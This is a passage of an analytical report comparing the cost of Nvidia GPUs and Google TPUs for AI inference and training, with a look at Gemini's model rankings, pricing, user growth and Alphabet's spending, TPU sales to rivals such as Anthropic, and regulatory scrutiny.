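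The like-for-like rules also left out two strengths of Nvidia's chips. One is FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. FP4 lowers the model's quality somewhat, but a chip can work faster because it has less data to move. Blackwell chips have circuits for FP4 and Ironwood chips don't, so Nvidia leads wherever a lab accepts the lower quality.

The other is split serving, also called disaggregated serving. Reading a request takes a lot of calculation, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so many operators give the two jobs to separate groups of chips tuned for each. When Ibarra and colleagues compared a rack of GB300s using split serving with Ironwood using ordinary serving, the GB300s delivered about 30% more output per dollar in the middle of the range. Google has used split serving for Gemini for years, but the public TPU software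 didn't yet have a fully optimised version. Ibarra and colleagues expected TPUs to catch up within a few months.

### Newer chips from both companies

Nvidia has since started shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analysed early results from the cloud company CoreWeave and put Rubin's cost at $3.57 an hour for each GPU, compared with $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300. Rubin was still cheaper per token than the GB200 because it generates more tokens per hour. The GB200 cost about 1.5 times as much per token at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times as much at 200.

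CoreWeave got these results on a pre-production rack with an older DeepSeek model. SemiAnalysis hadn't verified them, and they didn't include a TPU. Still, with FP4 and split serving switched on, Rubin's cost was about a third lower than the GB200's, which is a larger difference than Ironwood's 19% advantage over the B200. The tests differ too much to calculate the gap between Rubin and Ironwood, but Ironwood probably isn't the cheaper chip for an outside lab that uses FP4 and split serving. That would fit Baker's view that Google's lead was temporary.

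Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Ironwood costs Google itself $1.03 an hour, so a Rubin GPU has to do about three and a half times as much work to match it on cost. Google also has the newer TPU 8i, which adds circuits for FP4 and has three times as much on-chip memory as Ironwood. Its new network cuts the longest route between chips in a group of about 1,000 from 16 steps to 7. SemiAnalysis expects the 8i to be competitive with Rubin, but bases that forecast on the chip's design.

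### How much of the saving is Google's alone

In the race against Anthropic, Google's chip cost advantage depends on how much less it pays for TPUs than its customers do. In the September test, Ironwood delivered 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at Google's internal cost, and 50.4% more at the outside buyer's price. The outside buyer therefore pays about 17% more than Google for the same work (1.767 / 1.504). In the 2025 training model, the break-even points of 19% and 15% imply that Anthropic pays about 27% more than Google when it rents TPUs, because Google adds a margin.

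At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost Google about $0.154, compared with $0.181 for a lab that buys TPUs and $0.222 for one that uses B200s. A lab can therefore get about three-fifths of Google's saving over B200s by buying TPUs from Google. The remaining 17% difference matters at this scale, but a competitor could make it up with a somewhat more efficient model.

Google's chips may differ from Nvidia's more in software than in price. Google built its TPU software for its own teams and put most of its effort into JAX, its programming framework. Most outside researchers use PyTorch, which ran poorly on TPUs. Teams at Meta's research lab used PyTorch on TPUs from 2020 to 2023, and then Meta's leaders cancelled the contracts. Anthropic can work around such problems because it employs former Google compiler experts and writes its own low-level code.

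Smaller customers have had a much worse deal. In a November 2025 benchmark, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the previous TPU generation was about five times worse than Nvidia's GPUs on performance per dollar. Patel and colleagues rejected the result because it relied on public software that was only a few months old and on Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which they said no major customer pays. That is a fair defence of the chip, but a start-up without much bargaining power or a team of TPU specialists might have paid close to that price and used that software.

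Google is trying to fix this with TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device instead of translating everything into JAX first. The September results used TorchTPU, and Google planned to release it publicly in October 2026. It should make new models much easier to get running, though engineers will still have to write some TPU-specific code to make them fast.

A lab can benefit from TPUs without using them. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy elsewhere. They think Nvidia prefers to give its largest customers a discount in effect, by investing in them, instead of lowering its official price. If a lab gets 30% off its GPU costs, Google's training cost advantage over it at equal MFU falls from 50% to about 29%. It is hard to know how much of this saving OpenAI owes to the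 TPU, since Nvidia had other reasons to invest in its largest customers.

### Nvidia's reply

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected nearly all of this in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Nvidia offered "the best performance per TCO in the world, bar none", and complained that Google wouldn't submit TPUs to SemiAnalysis's benchmark to prove otherwise. Five months later SemiAnalysis published benchmark results for Ironwood, which beat both Blackwell chips on cost over much of the range. Huang's claim is wrong as a statement about every kind of work, but it holds up much better for a customer who wants FP4, split serving and software that works on the first day.

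Huang's better argument was about flexibility. Patel argued that AI consists mostly of the same multiplications over and over, which is what a TPU does best. Huang answered that the big gains come from changing the algorithms, and that CUDA lets researchers try almost anything. His example was hybrid models, which combine standard attention with a different mechanism. A TPU can handle a new design, but this takes time and scarce engineers. Google's engineers got Qwen3.5, a hybrid, to run well on Ironwood only after hundreds of hours of work and a good deal of new low-level code.

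Switching away from CUDA is easier for the companies that buy most of the chips. Patel pointed out that five cloud companies account for about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and can write their own low-level code. Huang replied that most of the GPUs they buy are for their own customers, who want CUDA, and that Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's software run twice as fast. These points can both be true, because CUDA protects Nvidia's sales to the thousands of smaller companies that rent GPUs by the hour but gives it much less protection against Google or Anthropic.

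Huang also argued that avoiding Nvidia saves little, because the makers of custom chips earn margins of about 65%, compared with Nvidia's 70%. Even on those figures, a custom chip that costs as much to make as Nvidia's would sell for 14% less. With Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% in the latest quarter, the difference is 28%, and it is larger on Baker's lower estimate of Broadcom's margin. Huang's argument is stronger for companies that rent TPUs, since they pay Google's margin as well as Broadcom's.

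Huang's most quoted remark was that TPU growth is "100% Anthropic". That leaves out Google, whose AI lab Ibarra and colleagues expect to keep using more TPUs than Anthropic until about 2029. It also leaves out Google Cloud's other TPU customers and OpenAI, which reportedly plans to become one. But Huang was right that outside demand depends heavily on Anthropic.

Huang also explained Anthropic's choice by its need for funding rather than by price. Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic when it had few other sources of money, he said, and in return it used their chips. Nvidia wasn't ready to make investments of that size, which he called his mistake. Nvidia has since invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has kept ordering TPUs, which suggests that it finds them good value. But it is also renting Nvidia GPUs, and Broadcom's loans make TPUs easier to afford, so its orders are weaker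 evidence than the September test that TPUs are cheaper.

### Nvidia after Huang

Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. According to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the company's chairman said the resignation followed the disclosure of personal behaviour that went against its code of conduct. The board said it didn't intend to reinstate him. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and told investors on the earnings call five days later that it was "business as usual".

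Nvidia's results gave no sign that it was losing sales to TPUs. It reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It expected $130 billion in the next quarter and raised its growth forecast for the year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kress told CNBC the largest cloud companies wanted more capacity and "are all continuing to be with us". The quarter ended before Huang left, so of these figures only the forecasts cover the company without him.

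Nvidia's gross margin was also 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. If cheaper TPUs were forcing it to cut prices, the margin should have fallen. But investments in customers don't reduce gross margin, so the figure doesn't rule out the hidden discounts that Patel and colleagues described. Nvidia can also keep its prices up while chips are scarce, even if a TPU would do the same work for less. Prices may soon change, because rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

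The speed of the Rubin launch may matter more to Google than the change of chief executive, since Baker attributed much of Google's lead to Blackwell's late arrival. Google can't count on another such delay. According to Kerravala, the big cloud companies got Rubin into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took, and it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter.

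## Whether cheaper computing has put Google ahead

Google has had cheaper chips than most of its competitors since at least late 2025, so the savings should show up in its results by now. In November 2026, its best model ranked third and was priced much lower than Anthropic's best. Its cloud revenue had doubled in a year, but Alphabet was spending more cash than its operations brought in.

### The best model

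Artificial Analysis' (2026) Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. About 60% of the score now comes from tests whose questions or answers are secret, so labs can't easily train their models on them. On 18 November, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

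Google's rank changed a lot during 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the index early in the year, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's best model, and in September its top six included no Google model. On 27 October, Google's best model ranked sixth. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 and took first place, although at first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it. Anthropic retook the lead twelve days later with Fable 5.2.

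Google owned its chips, cloud and models throughout, so ownership can't explain why it dropped out of the top six and then recovered. The two labs ahead of it in November rent most of their computing, and OpenAI does most of its work on Nvidia's GPUs. Owning the stack may have helped Google release models quickly (Neon was its fourth in seven weeks), but OpenAI and Anthropic were also releasing new versions every couple of months.

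Neon does better on some narrower tests. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, it scored 59 in Google's own coding tool, practically tied with Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored 58 in Anthropic's tool. It also leads on the presentation quality of office work. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) reports that Neon came second on SimpleBench, a separate test of common-sense reasoning.

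### The price of using it

Google has mostly advertised Neon on price. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost, and Artificial Analysis's figures support this claim, at least in comparison with Anthropic. The table gives list prices per million tokens and the average cost and time per Intelligence Index task.

| Model | Score | Input / output price | Cost per task | Time per task |
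|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $8 / $40 | $26.54 | 44 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $3 / $15 | $6.44 | 21 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $4 / $20 | $7.76 | 36 minutes |

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable costs about four times as much per task as Neon, even though Anthropic had just cut its token prices by 20%. Some customers will pay that for a score four points higher. The coding results are less favorable to Anthropic, because the scores are about equal and Neon costs $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable.

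Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this difference. Outside labs pay roughly 17 to 27% more than Google for the same work on a TPU, far less than four times as much. Most of the difference must come from the models themselves, how many tokens they use, and the profit each company wants to make. Google charges 25% less per token for Neon than Carbon's standard price, and it makes the chips for both models.

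OpenAI's prices also cast doubt on the idea that chip costs decide who is cheapest. On 17 November Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI, which relies mostly on Nvidia chips, had most of the models on the cost frontier, meaning those that no competitor beats on both score and cost per task. Neon came out a day later and may have displaced some of them. OpenAI may be selling at a loss, as Baker thought Google could, so its low prices don't prove that its costs are low.

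### Users

Google has gained users faster than its models have improved relative to competitors'. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and later reached a billion, although it added only about 50 million in the last three months before doing so. Developers and businesses were putting nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, more than four times the rate a year earlier. The research firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of Americans' prompts to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't publish its sample sizes or margins of error, but a change that large is unlikely to be noise.

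In October Google removed two of the three Gemini models that free accounts could use, leaving only the smallest, Flash-Lite, even though cheap computing should let it give away more than its competitors can. It also limited Gemini 4 Argon, its best model at the time, to paying consumers. Google gave no reason for the cut to free accounts, but a shortage of chips is a likely one. Pichai told investors that month that Argon's usage had grown quickly despite limited computing capacity, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call. Alphabet doesn't publish the Gemini app's revenue or its number of daily users, so it is hard to tell how much the app's billion monthly users are worth.

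### Cloud and Search

The best evidence that Google's chips are paying off comes from its cloud business. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion, and the operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year. Companies often have to cut prices or spend heavily on sales to grow that fast, but Google became more profitable. Part of the growth came from selling TPU systems. Alphabet didn't say how much, but it told investors that growth was very strong without those sales.

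But the margin doesn't show that Google has a cost advantage over every other cloud company. Amazon, which also has its own chips, earned a cloud margin of about 39% in the same quarter, and all cloud companies can charge more while computing is scarce.

Search revenue grew 12% to $63.4 billion, after growing 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. Analysts had expected 15% growth (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The number of searches grew faster than at any time in five years, but Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that paid clicks on ads rose only 8% and the average price of a click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together, those increases produce revenue growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04).

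Google attributed part of the slowdown to AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of Search, which earns less from advertising than ordinary results do. It didn't say how much less. Pichai compared the change to the arrival of smartphones, when Google also improved the product first and worked out the advertising later. That approach worked well then, but for now Google's most popular AI features are replacing some of the searches whose ads pay for its data centres.

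### Paying for the data centres

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, more than double what it spent a year earlier, while its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash. That left free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. The third-quarter figure includes a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine, but free cash flow would still have been about minus $3.9 billion without it.

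Alphabet has therefore started to rely on outside money. In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic raised a similar amount, about $79 billion, in a share sale in November.

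Alphabet can afford much larger commitments, though. Its purchase commitments of $924.4 billion, which cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, equal less than two years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of computing commitments equal about thirteen years of its revenue. Advertising profits no longer cover all of Google's AI spending, but they still make it a far safer borrower than Anthropic.

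Alphabet's Class A shares still fell 12.64% on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, wrote that demand was fine but Alphabet was paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought cloud had performed well and that "the problem is everything else", especially slow growth in Search and the fear that AI was taking business from it.

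Lango's explanation fits the quarter better, because operating income still rose 30% from a year earlier and people were searching more. But the two problems are connected, because most of Alphabet's profit still comes from advertising. If Search keeps slowing down, Alphabet will have to borrow more or build less. Operating income of $40.6 billion was also $2.6 billion below forecasts. In Wheatley's article, Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com argued that this shortfall mattered more than the drop in net income, which came mostly from losses on investments, because AI spending had started to reduce profits as well as cash. He expected depreciation to make this worse.

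The $300 billion figure for Alphabet's 2027 spending is best treated as an estimate, because reports of the company's guidance differ. Gerut gives the figure, and Wheatley writes that the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, repeated plans to exceed it. But the Associated Press, cited by EconoTimes, reported only that she expected spending to "increase significantly" and would give details with the next results, and Parekh reports the same guidance. If Alphabet does spend $300 billion, it would need about $130 billion from savings or outside funding, assuming its operations keep bringing in cash at the third quarter's rate.

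### Power and buildings

Google can't use its cheap TPUs without buildings and electricity to run them. Electricity was already its main bottleneck in 2025, and it has since committed to much more data centre space and power. Rijo reports $130.5 billion of leases on data centres and energy that haven't started yet. Alphabet has also expanded on its promise to cover Fluidstack's rent, giving $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Google has to pay if the tenants of those buildings stop paying.

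Google also expected to use more computing from other companies in the fourth quarter, and warned that this would hurt its cloud margin. On that capacity, it pays another company's profit margin, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Google's guarantees of other companies' bills get data centres built sooner, but they leave it exposed if AI demand falls, because those companies and its own customers could get into financial trouble at the same time.

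### Selling TPUs to competitors

Despite these shortages, Google has begun to sell its chips outright. It started with smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack, which run TPUs in their own data centres, according to 龙's article *OpenAI拟采购谷歌TPU芯片，英伟达主导地位遭受挑战* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Companies including Apple and the trading firm Citadel Securities have rented TPUs from Google's cloud. Parekh also lists Meta as a customer.

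On 27 October 2026 Oracle became the first large rival cloud to sign up. It is buying both of Google's eighth-generation chips, the 8t and the 8i, and will rent them out from 2027 to large customers that it shares with Google. Neither company has named these customers. Parekh hints that one is OpenAI, which uses Oracle heavily and reportedly wants TPUs.

Parekh cites one analyst's estimate of $138 billion for these sales in 2028, more than Google Cloud's entire revenue at its current rate of about $123 billion a year. For now the sales use up cash, because Google has to buy the parts and build the systems before customers pay. Kurian told investors that Google had a signed contract for all of this inventory.

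The obvious objection is that Google supplies its competitors with chips. Anthropic's first order was for about a million TPUs, of which it would buy roughly 400,000 and rent 600,000. Ibarra and colleagues project that by 2029 Anthropic, which currently has the best model, will use more TPUs than Google DeepMind. While chips are scarce, supplying Anthropic leaves Google with fewer TPUs for Gemini.

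Kurian said in April that Google can make money even when a competitor wins. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights, and couldn't own more than 15%. It has since agreed to invest up to $40 billion more in the company. Google also earns money from OpenAI, which has rented Nvidia GPUs from Google Cloud and in October agreed to offer its models there.

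But Google earns much less from a Claude customer than from a Gemini customer. Anthropic spent about 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and Google shares that spending with Broadcom, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Google also depends on Anthropic being able to pay. At the time of its October filing, Anthropic's commitments to Google Cloud equalled about a fifth of the cloud business's $561 billion of signed orders. Another $16.8 billion of Alphabet's orders comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

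If Google had refused to sell TPUs to Anthropic, Anthropic would probably still have caught up, because it also buys from Nvidia and Amazon. But refusing would have slowed Anthropic down while computing was short, and left more TPUs for Gemini. Selling therefore looks like a good decision for Alphabet's shareholders, but a worse one for people at Google who want Gemini to be the best model.

### Competition regulators

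Regulators could limit Google's advantage, but they have mostly targeted how it distributes its products. The American judge who let Google keep Chrome in September 2025 also banned exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google can still pay phone makers to feature its products. The ruling makes it easier for a company like OpenAI to get its assistant onto phones, but it doesn't restrict Google's TPUs or cloud business. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The Justice Department had originally wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025.

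The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has looked more directly at the links between clouds and labs. In January 2025 its staff published a study of Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon, and OpenAI's with Microsoft. The staff warned that such deals could make it hard for a lab to change suppliers and give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor, but the study didn't require any changes. Wallstreetcn reported on 1 October 2026 that the FTC was stepping up an investigation of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, although officials said they wouldn't get in the way of American dominance in AI. If that investigation covers the labs' computing contracts, it could affect Google's business with Anthropic.

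Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation. When it finished its study of the cloud market in July 2025, it recommended a closer look at Amazon and Microsoft but not at Google. In November 2025, the European Commission also opened cloud investigations into Amazon and Microsoft but not Google, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. Being a distant third in cloud has helped Google with these regulators.

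Both authorities have been stricter about Search and Android. In October 2025 the British one gained the power to set rules for Google's search business, including AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. In January 2026 the Commission began working out how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. Alphabet has set aside $1.0 billion for two Digital Markets Act fines that it is appealing, on top of the $5.2 billion it paid over Android. The combined $6.2 billion is about an eighth of one quarter's capital expenditure. Losing Gemini's privileged place on Android phones would therefore probably hurt Google more than the fines.
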